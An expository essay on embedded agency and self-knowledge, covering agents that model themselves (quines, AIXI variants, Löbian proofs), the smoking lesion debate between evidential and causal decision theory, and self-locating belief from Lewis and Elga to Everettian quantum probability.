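A quine is an instruction whose output is a copy of the instruction. A program can use the same trick to obtain its own code and reason about it. Demski and Garrabrant use quines to write an agent and its world as two programs that refer to each other.

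A footnote in Bensinger's (2013) blog post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* claims that an agent can't explicitly represent itself in its totality, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. In the comments, one reader called this obviously false because of quines. Another replied that a quine contains only its source code, not the contents of the machine's registers and memory or the voltages in its circuits. The first reader objected that every description has to stop at some level of detail. But many of an agent's questions about itself concern its current state. For example, the program that defines a neural network's neurons and learning rule may not be enough to explain why the network misclassified something, since the values it acquired in training matter too.

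The code counts as part of the agent's background knowledge, along with the laws. Two copies of a program can have the same code but different memory contents, so neither copy can use a quine to work out which one it is.

A participant in the exchange suggested that a program running on its own dedicated hardware could work out the parts of its state it cannot read by simulating itself from the start. He agreed that this assumes the program takes no input from its surroundings. The program also has to know what its memory contained when it started.

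If the ready state is complete, the regress argument fails. For a program that started with blank memory and has followed deterministic rules without input, the code and the number of steps it has run determine its entire state, including the part of its memory that stores the code and that number. But the program needs time to work out its state from them, and its state changes while it does so.

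The size argument does apply to an agent that could be in many different states. Suppose its memory has 1,000 two-valued cells and it sets aside 100 of them for a model of itself. The model can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, but the memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so at any one time the model must leave out most of the differences between those states. The agent may still be able to look up any cell. Another participant likewise distinguished what an agent can represent about itself at a given time from what it can find out over time. He also suggested that an agent could build an exact replica of itself outside its own body and consult that. In nomic toy theory, this would fail if only partial ready states were available, because an interaction could then copy only Poisson variables.

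### Predicting oneself from one's own behavior

An agent can also learn about itself from evidence, as it does about anything else. Bensinger points out that people discovered neurons by opening other people's heads and inferring that their own contained them too. He argues that introspection, though fallible, can also provide evidence. For example, if an AI can sense how much memory it is using, it can infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

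*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal theory of agents that predict their own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. After each action and each observation, the agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in. It uses these beliefs to calculate the probability of its next action given everything it has done and observed so far, and this probability is its self-model.

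To predict its own actions, the agent needs its entire history but not access to its code or internal state. The model doesn't count the space needed to store that history. The agent is in the same position as the outside observer with the notebook. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions about its own actions converge to the correct probabilities. But predicting its actions correctly may not tell the agent what state it is in. If two internal states led to the same actions in every situation, the agent couldn't distinguish them from any history.

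Game theorists say that beliefs contain a grain of truth when they give the true universe a probability above zero. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that predicts itself. The agent uses all its hypotheses to calculate what to do, so adding a hypothesis that describes its behavior may change that behavior.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a case where the guarantee fails. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The paper's variant, joint AIXI, uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its observations and its own actions. Its behavior is harder to compute than anything in that set, so none of its hypotheses is correct about the agent.

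Wyeth and Hutter place the agent in a simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the prediction that this will continue. A standard rescaling of the agent's probabilities, so that they always sum to 1, removes the problem for deterministic environments. The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

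One remedy is to give the agent a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The agent can then include its own behavior among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use this approach, along with an alternative of their own, to build agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the reflective version of AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so this approach doesn't help an agent that is too small to model itself.

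*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent of limited size as an automaton that occupies a finite part of a larger computation. For example, the agent could be a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules about their neighbors. The agent's output and next internal state both depend on its present input and internal state.

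One proposal is that an agent that can't read all of its own state should aim for behavior that is complex but still predictable from its past experience. Producing complex behavior and predicting it both use the agent's limited capacity, so more capacity for one leaves less for the other. In experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks struggled to sustain this kind of behavior, while deep linear networks did better as their capacity increased.

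The automaton's internal state drives its behavior, but the objective concerns its future inputs and outputs, and the automaton could do well without a description of that state. Lewandowski and colleagues also consider an idealized agent that controls its own experience by reading from and writing to an internal boundary. Even this agent can directly access only what is on the boundary.

### When an agent knows what it will do

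A very accurate self-model creates a different problem. To compare two actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each of them. If it is already certain that it won't take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of an outcome B given A is

P(B | A) = P(B and A)/P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which an agent chooses badly even though no probabilities are involved. The agent knows its own code, cares only about money, and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the 5.

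Let P be the statement that taking the 5 would get the agent $5 and taking the 10 would get it nothing. If P had a proof, the agent would find it, take the 5 and get $5. The part about the 10 would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an if-statement counts as true when its condition is false. So we can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove this about a statement, the statement has a proof. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

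This agent has trouble reasoning about an action that it can prove it won't take, even though nothing about the agent is hidden from it.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid undefined probabilities by requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Suppose an agent is confident that it will turn left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because it would be damaged. If it always turns left for this reason, its reasoning is faulty.

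The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random, at times it can't predict, and learn what usually follows. But a random lapse can have different consequences from a settled choice. In another of their examples, a security guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but nobody would hire a guard who could be expected to steal.

### The smoking lesion

In the cosmic-ray example, the agent treats turning right as a sign of something wrong inside it. Decision theorists discuss a similar pattern in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a disease and an urge to smoke, so smokers get the disease more often. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* describes a version in which nobody can test for the lesion.

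Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it smoke. Smoking is worth 10, and the lesion costs 100:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Among smokers, the proportion with the lesion is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Among people who abstain, it is 10%. So the theory gives:

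- smoking: 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80
- abstaining: −0.1 × 100 = −10

It therefore recommends abstaining.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. Smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so the agent should use the same probability of having it for both actions. If that probability is 0.5, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. The difference is 10 at any probability, because smoking is better by 10 in both columns of the table.

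Many people think causal theory is right here, since abstaining can't remove a lesion. The act is useful evidence about the agent, but an agent that abstains gives up 10 for better evidence without becoming any healthier.

### The tickle defense

Some defenders of evidential theory argue that it also recommends smoking once we account for what the agent knows about itself. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells with the argument that evidential theory can respond to causal concerns during deliberation. This is known as the tickle defense, after the urge, or "tickle", that the agent feels before acting.

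Suppose that in a group of 1,800 people, everyone with the lesion has the urge, and so does one in nine of those without it. Ninety percent of people with the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody without the urge smokes.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Has the urge and smokes | 810 | 90 |
| Has the urge and abstains | 90 | 10 |
| Has no urge and abstains | 0 | 800 |

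These numbers match the original problem, since 90% of the 900 smokers and 10% of the 900 abstainers have the lesion. But among people who have the urge, the proportion is 90% for smokers and abstainers alike. An agent that notices its urge therefore already has strong evidence that it has the lesion, and its choice adds no further evidence. Evidential theory now gives −80 for smoking and −90 for abstaining, so it favors smoking by 10, as causal theory does.

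The defense works only if the lesion affects the choice solely through something the agent can observe. Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so the agent needs to know only those. In Huttegger's version, the agent doesn't have to know everything at the start. As it deliberates, it becomes more confident that the state of the world doesn't depend on its choice. Critics reply that this makes the two theories agree only under further, questionable assumptions.

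Even after the agent learns whether it has the urge, it must also remain uncertain about what it will do. In the example, nobody without the urge smokes. An agent that knows it has no urge therefore has no smokers like itself to compare with, so the value of smoking is undefined under evidential theory, as it was for an agent certain of its own action.

### What if the urge is hidden too?

People are often wrong about their own motives, and an urge can influence behavior without anyone noticing it. If the agent can't observe the urge, its choice is its only evidence about the lesion, and evidential decision theory again assigns the values −80 and −10.

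The defense can also fail when introspection is slightly unreliable. Suppose the agents in the example have an inner sense that reports whether they have the urge and is right 90% of the time. If an agent's inner sense reports an urge and the agent smokes, its chance of having the lesion is still 90%, because only people with the urge smoke. But abstaining would be evidence that the report was wrong. Among people who abstain, 90 with the urge would get a positive report, including 81 with the lesion. Another 80 people without the urge would also get a positive report. The chance of the lesion after a positive report and abstaining is therefore 81/170, or about 48%. Evidential theory gives −80 for smoking and about −48 for abstaining, so it still recommends abstaining.

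Evidential theory would recommend smoking after a positive report only if the inner sense were right more than about 98.5% of the time. After a negative report, the two theories would still disagree if there were any chance of error, because smoking would show that the report was wrong. These results depend on the example, but they suggest that fairly good self-knowledge may not be enough to make the theories agree.

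The laws and the ready state can determine whether an agent has the self-knowledge it needs. Take a pointer with two possible positions and two possible momenta, 0 and 1, and count modulo 2. Its record is its position. Momentum 1 plays the part of the lesion, causing a disease and making the agent smoke 90% of the time instead of 10%. Suppose the pointer drifts for one step before the agent chooses:

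| Starting position | What the agent knows before it chooses | Evidential theory favors |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0 | Its momentum, which equals its position | Smoking, by 10 |
| Equally likely to be 0 or 1 | Nothing about its momentum | Abstaining, by 70 |

Causal theory favors smoking by 10 in both cases. The cases have the same payoffs, law and influence of the momentum, and differ only in the ready state. If the pointer stayed still, or if the agent had to choose before it drifted, the ready state wouldn't help and evidential theory would favor abstaining in both cases.

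*Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski, 2017) points out a more basic problem with the original example, which it calls ill-posed. If the people in the example follow evidential theory, the setup gives them no inclination to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, so it can't be true that 90% of those with the lesion smoke. The statistics could come from people who choose in some other way, but then the agent needs a reason to think that the lesion influences its own choice as it influences theirs. If the agent just compares −80 with −10, the lesion plays no part in its decision.

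### Agents that don't know what they value

Demski therefore looks for a version in which the hidden feature does affect the agent's calculation. His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines them with the robot's values to choose an action. The part with the beliefs has no information about the values and can't observe the calculation, which blocks the tickle defense. So the robot's values affect everything it does, but it can learn about them only from its actions.

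Half of the robots love smoking and value it at 10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of those robots, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this but not which type they are.

Under causal theory, the smoke-lovers should smoke, since smoking doesn't affect whether the hunter comes. For evidential theory, suppose every robot occasionally smokes at random, so that the robots have some evidence of what smoking indicates. The smoke-lovers then end up smoking slightly more often than the others. If they smoked no more often than the others, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would want to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would be very strong evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would want to abstain.

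A reader of the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type and a small rate of random smoking, the smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots. A robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining is also worth −50, so it has no reason to change. If random smoking occurs 1% of the time, nearly all the smoke-lovers miss out on smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway.

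If more than 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke more, because abstaining no longer offers much hope. At 95%, for example, they smoke about 53% of the time.

Demski argues that the robots couldn't avoid this by choosing a policy in advance, because they have no position of greater ignorance from which to choose it. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but he thinks the design is not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, or a particularly bad model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

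Another reader replied that this kind of ignorance can also hurt agents that follow causal theory. Suppose smoking makes smoke-lovers happy but then ill, so that it is worth 10 to them if the hunter destroys them before the illness starts and −90 if not. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows causal theory gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows evidential theory reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smoked, the hunter would certainly destroy it before it became ill. It therefore correctly values smoking at 10.

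This reader traced both examples to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is the other type of robot, but still uses a smoke-lover's values in that case. If it used each type's own values instead, smoking in Demski's example would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, and abstaining would be worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. All the robots would do the same calculation and smoke. Their choices would then give no evidence about their type, and the two theories would agree. The robots would still lose out by not knowing their type, since half of them would smoke without wanting to, but they would lose the same amount under either theory.

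I find this diagnosis convincing for Demski's robots, but it doesn't apply to hidden features that leave an agent's values unchanged, such as the lesion.

Another reply defended causal theory by comparing the reader's example to a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch terribly. Someone who doesn't know whether they are good or evil, and who lives among mostly evil people, should leave the sword alone. A person with some ability to introspect might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and conclude that they were good. But that feeling would be a "tickle", extra information that the robots don't have.

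### What the agent has to know for the theories to agree

We can write the two theories side by side. Let r be the agent's record just before it chooses, and let h be a hidden feature that none of its actions can affect. If U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when the hidden feature is h, then

evidential value of a = Σ P(h | r, a) U(a, h)
causal value of a = Σ P(h | r) U(a, h)

where we add up over all the possible values of h. The two are equal for every action if, given the record, the choice provides no further information about the hidden feature. So when the only correlation comes from a hidden feature, whether the theories disagree depends on what the agent can infer about itself before it acts.

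Demski reports the stronger claim that the two theories would be the same if ideal agents could take into account every input to their decision process. He thinks he found it in a paper he could no longer locate. A reader of his post supported the claim by arguing that cutting the causal links into the decision makes no difference if the agent knows its internal state just before the decision calculation and only this state influences the result. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, because we don't know how to draw causal diagrams for an agent that is uncertain about the result of a calculation.

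The record also includes what the agent has done so far. The same reader described an agent that could attempt a mission with a 50% chance of success, or first run a calculation that would change its estimate to 1% or 99%. If such an agent always ran the calculation, attempting the mission would normally be a sign that the estimate had come out at 99%. The reader argued that an agent following evidential theory would therefore skip the calculation and attempt the mission. Demski answered that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation, which removes the misleading evidence. The reader later accepted that the example rested on a confusion.

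Causal and evidential theory can disagree even when an agent has complete access to its own state. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Causal theory recommends defecting, because each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does. But both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents use evidential reasoning and can cooperate, because each expects its copy to make the same choice.

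If each copy can read its entire state but hasn't yet worked out what it will do, its choice is still evidence about the other copy, because both are doing the same calculation. A comment on *The Smoking Lesion* draws a similar contrast with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards agents that it expects to leave some money behind. The predictor responds to the agent's disposition to choose, whereas the disposition to smoke is harmless and only shares a cause with the disease. An agent can settle whether it has the lesion by reading its urge, but it has to finish making its own decision to find out what its copy will do.

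## Is ignorance of one's hidden state the same as not knowing where one is?

An agent that has a copy may know what both of them will do without knowing which of the two it is. It would then lack what philosophers call a self-locating belief, a belief about which person, place or time in the world is one's own. Someone can lack such a belief while knowing everything else about the world, which seems different from not knowing one's own momentum. But whether a question about an agent's hidden part is self-locating can depend on what else is in the agent's world.

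### Knowing all the facts

*Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner, 2009) describes a man who looks in a mirror without realizing that it is one. He sees a man with an ink spot on his collar and thinks, "His collar is stained." He has a reason to change his shirt only when he thinks, "My collar is stained." The philosopher John Perry called words like "my" in such thoughts essential indexicals, because no description can replace them. The man could believe that the person with a certain name and address has a stained collar and still not realize that he is that person.

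*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) discusses another of Perry's examples. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library but still doesn't know who or where he is.

Lewis then imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, so Lewis concludes that they lack another kind of knowledge. A god who found out which one he was would correctly ascribe to himself a property that the other god doesn't have, such as living on the tallest mountain.

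Not knowing a hidden momentum is usually different from the ignorance of David Lewis's two gods, who know the complete state of their world but not which god each of them is. Anyone who knew the complete state of the world would also know the momentum.

Lewis explains how Lingens could find out where he is. Lingens can see his surroundings, and the books may eventually convince him that exactly one person in the world is in that perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor. This works only if nobody else is in the same situation. If someone else were, Lingens could read every book in the library and still not know which of the two he was.

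### Two copies with different hidden bits

The following example is original to this reference. Two copies of an agent each have a record and a hidden bit. Both records are 0, but the hidden bit is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. Both copies know all of this, and their surroundings are exactly alike.

Each copy can ask, "Which bit is mine?" This question is about the copy's own hidden part, but it is also self-locating because the copies already know the complete state of their world.

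Suppose the law adds each copy's hidden bit to its record at every step, modulo 2:

| | Copy with bit 0 | Copy with bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Record after one step | 0 | 1 |

After one step, each copy can infer its bit, just as an agent with a drifting pointer known to start at 0 can infer the pointer's momentum. If the bit never influences the record, directly or through the surroundings, the two copies' records stay identical forever under deterministic laws, and neither copy ever learns its bit.

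The test for whether a hidden variable affects the record is therefore the same whether the agent doesn't yet know which state the world is in or doesn't yet know which agent in the world it is.

Like the pointer, the copies need a ready state. If both records could have started at 1 instead of 0, a record of 1 after one step could belong to either copy.

The two kinds of ignorance differ in how an outsider can resolve them. If there is only one agent, an outsider who knows its hidden bit can tell the agent what it is. If there are two copies, they learn nothing new from hearing that one of them has bit 0 and the other has bit 1. Hearing that the copy on the left has bit 1 doesn't help either, unless the copies can tell left from right. If they can't, the outsider has to give them different messages, depending on their bits.

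Giving the two copies different records doesn't necessarily tell them their bits. Suppose someone ignores the bits and tosses a coin to decide which copy gets a red hat and which gets a blue one. A copy that sees its hat is red can now identify itself as the one in the red hat, but it doesn't know whether that copy has bit 0 or bit 1. These are two different possible states of the world, so the copy's self-locating ignorance has become ordinary ignorance of a hidden variable. Announcing to both copies that the one in the red hat has bit 1 would now let each work out its own bit.

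### How confident should each copy be?

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that each copy should consider itself equally likely to be either one. His indifference principle applies to any two subjectively indistinguishable situations in the same possible world. Each copy in the example should therefore be 50% confident that its bit is 0.

The indifference principle doesn't apply to a lone agent with an unknown bit, because the bit's two values belong to different possible worlds. If the bit came from a source that produces 0 nine times out of ten, the agent should be 90% confident that it is 0. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to different worlds, since we would then have to think it as likely that we are brains in vats as that our lives are what they seem.

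In Elga's main example, Dr. Evil is on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from philosophers who never lie. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate and should surrender to avoid the risk. But Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by creating hundreds of brains in the same subjective state and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The philosophers could have responded by creating thousands of their own, and so on.

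Elga's argument for indifference uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga claims that Al should be 10% confident of heads in each of these cases:

- when he has just woken up
- if he then learns that he is Al
- if he instead learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails

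Only one set of credences satisfies all three claims:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al. To defend the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up learns exactly what the third claim describes. Elga argues that this gives him no evidence about the coin, because someone was going to wake up in that state either way.

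Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the argument is circular because this step is justified only if we already accept indifference. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to be 90% confident that he is Al. "Al and heads" and "duplicate and tails" then each have a probability of 9%. If he learns that one of them is true, he should be 50% confident of heads. He should be 10% confident only if he initially considered himself equally likely to be either man.

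Elga's reply to people who trust their memories is that whoever woke up from the coma experiment would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, whatever had really happened. This result does seem unattractive, but Elga's argument doesn't force someone who accepts it into a contradiction.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles treat uncertainty as if it were risk. If a fair process had assigned an agent to one of two bodies, the agent would face a risk, with known chances. In the example with hidden bits, nothing assigned the copies to their bodies, so a copy could perhaps decline to give an exact probability of being in either one. Weatherson also argues that such principles tend to be incoherent in paradoxical cases. With an infinite sequence of copies, for example, equal credences can't add up to 1 in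 the usual way, because their sum would be either zero or infinity.

The Sleeping Beauty problem combines ignorance of the world with ignorance of one's place in it. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because they consider the three possible awakenings equally likely. Elga's indifference principle implies that the two awakenings after tails are equally likely, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because heads and tails belong to different worlds.

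### Which branch is mine?

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement with two possible results splits the world into two branches, one for each result. Suppose a detector has measured whether a particle's spin is up or down, but Alice hasn't looked at the result yet. The physicist Lev Vaidman argued that she can be uncertain which branch she is on. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) develops this idea. On this account, there are now two copies of Alice, one on each branch. Even if both copies know the exact quantum state of the universe, each can wonder which one she is, like Lewis's gods.

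At first, the copies differ only in their surroundings, so Alice's ignorance isn't about a hidden part of herself. But if she looks directly at the particle, Sebens and Carroll estimate that her eyes would separate into branches in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. For a moment, the result is in her eyes but not yet in her record, which puts her in the same position as the copies with different hidden bits.

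If the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, most ignorance may be ignorance about where one is. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are about our location in a branching reality. If a hidden variable had different values on different branches, an agent wouldn't know its value because the agent wouldn't know which branch it was on. In Bohmian mechanics, by contrast, each particle has only one position, and not knowing that position is ordinary ignorance.

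Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, questions whether there are two Alices before she looks at the detector. We can write the same quantum state as two branches with an Alice on each, or as a single Alice next to a detector that has branched. On the second reading, she isn't on either branch yet, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. Kent adds that the boundaries between branches are partly conventional, so it is unclear what objective fact Alice could be missing.

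Sebens and Carroll accept that how we define branches is partly subjective. They prefer to say that everything branches together, because otherwise whether something had branched would depend on how we divided the world into parts. Kent's reading is simple while Alice's whole body is in one state, but it seems less natural once her eyes are in a different state on each branch.

### From separability to the Born rule

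Each branch has an amplitude, and its square is the branch's weight. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the total weight of the branches where it occurs. Experiments support this rule extremely well. If Alice applied indifference to branches, she would count them instead of adding their weights.

Sebens and Carroll show how counting branches can go wrong. Alice's first measurement produces an up branch and a down branch, each with weight 1/2, but she hasn't seen the result. If the result is up, another device measures a second particle, also unseen by Alice, and this splits the up branch into two branches of weight 1/4.

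| | Chance of down by counting branches | Chance of down by the Born rule |
|---|---|---|
| After the first measurement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the second measurement | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nothing about Alice or the first detector changed between the two measurements, so Sebens and Carroll argue that her credence shouldn't change either. They propose an epistemic separability principle, under which one's credence in being any one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on the state of the environment. In its quantum version, Alice's credences about a detector depend only on the joint quantum state of herself and that detector. Physicists represent this state with a reduced density matrix, which leaves out everything else.

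To derive the Born rule for two branches of equal weight, suppose the detector is connected to a screen that shows a heart or a diamond. There are two ways to wire it:

| | Up branch | Down branch |
|---|---|---|
| First wiring | Heart | Diamond |
| Second wiring | Diamond | Heart |

1. The wiring doesn't affect the joint state of Alice and the detector. The probability of down is therefore the same with both wirings.
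2. The wiring doesn't affect the joint state of Alice and the screen either, so the probability of a heart is also the same with both wirings.
3. With the first wiring, a heart appears exactly when the result is up. With the second, it appears exactly when the result is down.
4. So the probability of up with the first wiring equals the probability of down with the second, which equals the probability of down with the first. Each must be 1/2.

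If up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, changes to the environment can split the up branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each. Under the principle, this split doesn't affect Alice's credences about the detector. A similar argument with more screens shows that all three branches are equally likely. Two of them are up branches, so the probability of up is 2/3.

Sebens and Carroll also give a stronger version of the principle, on which it doesn't matter where or when the copies exist. It implies Elga's indifference for exact physical duplicates on the same branch. For observers with identical experiences anywhere in the quantum universe, it gives

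P(being observer i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of observer i's branch. Two copies with different hidden bits on the same branch should each be 50% confident that their bit is 0. If the copy with bit 0 is on a branch of weight 0.9 and the other is on a branch of weight 0.1, each should be 90% confident.

The formula also answers quantum versions of Sleeping Beauty, in which a measurement with equally weighted results replaces the coin. In the first version, Beauty wakes on both days if the result is up and on Monday only if it is down. In the second, she wakes only once, and if the first result is up, a second measurement determines the day:

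| | Monday, up | Tuesday, up | Monday, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two awakenings after up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A second measurement after up | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Beauty should agree with the thirders in the first version, because both awakenings are on the same branch and each has its full weight. She should agree with the halfers in the second, because a second measurement divides that weight between the awakenings.

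### Does the derivation assume its conclusion?

In *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, Dawid and Friederich (2019) argue that the quantum principle isn't a special case of the general one, and that the only reason to accept the quantum principle is the empirical success of quantum mechanics, including that of the Born rule.

The general principle is plausible partly because it excludes changes that create new copies of the agent elsewhere. News from Neptune shouldn't affect whether Dr. Evil thinks he is on the moon, unless the news is that Neptune has another copy of him. But when the second device measures its particle, the number of Alices rises from two to three, and under the quantum principle she should ignore this. Sebens and Carroll point out that Alice can do so without giving zero credence to being the extra Alice, whereas Dr. Evil could ignore a new copy on Neptune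 only by giving zero credence to being that copy. They admit that this doesn't fully justify the principle and call their derivation provisional.

A related worry is that physicists often justify using the reduced density matrix by its correct measurement statistics, which already relies on the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll instead justify using it because it determines how a system will change while isolated. Another problem, raised by Gao (2025) in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, is that if everything branches together, each copy of a distant observer may have a local state that no longer contains the amplitudes needed for the Born rule.

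The derivation doesn't use the Born rule as a premise, so it isn't circular in that sense. But someone who counts branches thinks the number of copies matters, and the quantum principle simply denies this. The argument seems to show only what follows if nothing but the local quantum state matters. Branch counting has its own problem, since the number of branches is usually not well defined. Steeger and Read defend derivations of this kind by starting from the conditions under which branches are isolated from each other, which they think Everettians should be certain about.

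### What an interaction can settle

Alice can end her uncertainty by looking at the detector, because the two copies will then have different records. Lingens needs a sign with his name and location. Dr. Evil could look outside, as long as the philosophers didn't control what his duplicate saw. All three can locate themselves by detecting differences in their surroundings, without access to a hidden part of themselves. The copies with different hidden bits have identical surroundings, so they can learn their bit only if a law lets it influence the record.

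In a perfectly symmetrical world with deterministic laws, two copies of an agent that are alike in every respect, including their hidden parts and surroundings, cannot learn which copy they are by interacting. Whatever one copy does to the other, the other does to it at the same moment, so their records never differ. Each could know its hidden state perfectly and still not know which copy it was.

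Before the measurement, no interaction would let Alice find out which result she will see, but the reason differs from the one in Bohmian mechanics. Sebens and Carroll say that if she knows the quantum state, she has nothing to be uncertain about, since one of her successors will see up and another will see down. In Bohmian mechanics, only one result will occur, but absolute uncertainty prevents her from predicting it.

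Alice may still have to decide what to do before the measurement. Suppose she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $50 if the result is down. After the measurement but before looking, each of her successors will be 50% confident of down, so each will expect a $25 return and value the bet at $5 after subtracting its price. Sebens and Carroll suggest that she should accept it, as if only one result would occur. They note that this reasoning works only if each successor cares just about her own branch. If the successors care about the average wealth of all the Alices, a second measurement that splits the up branch leaves one winner and two losers, and the bet loses an average of $3.33.
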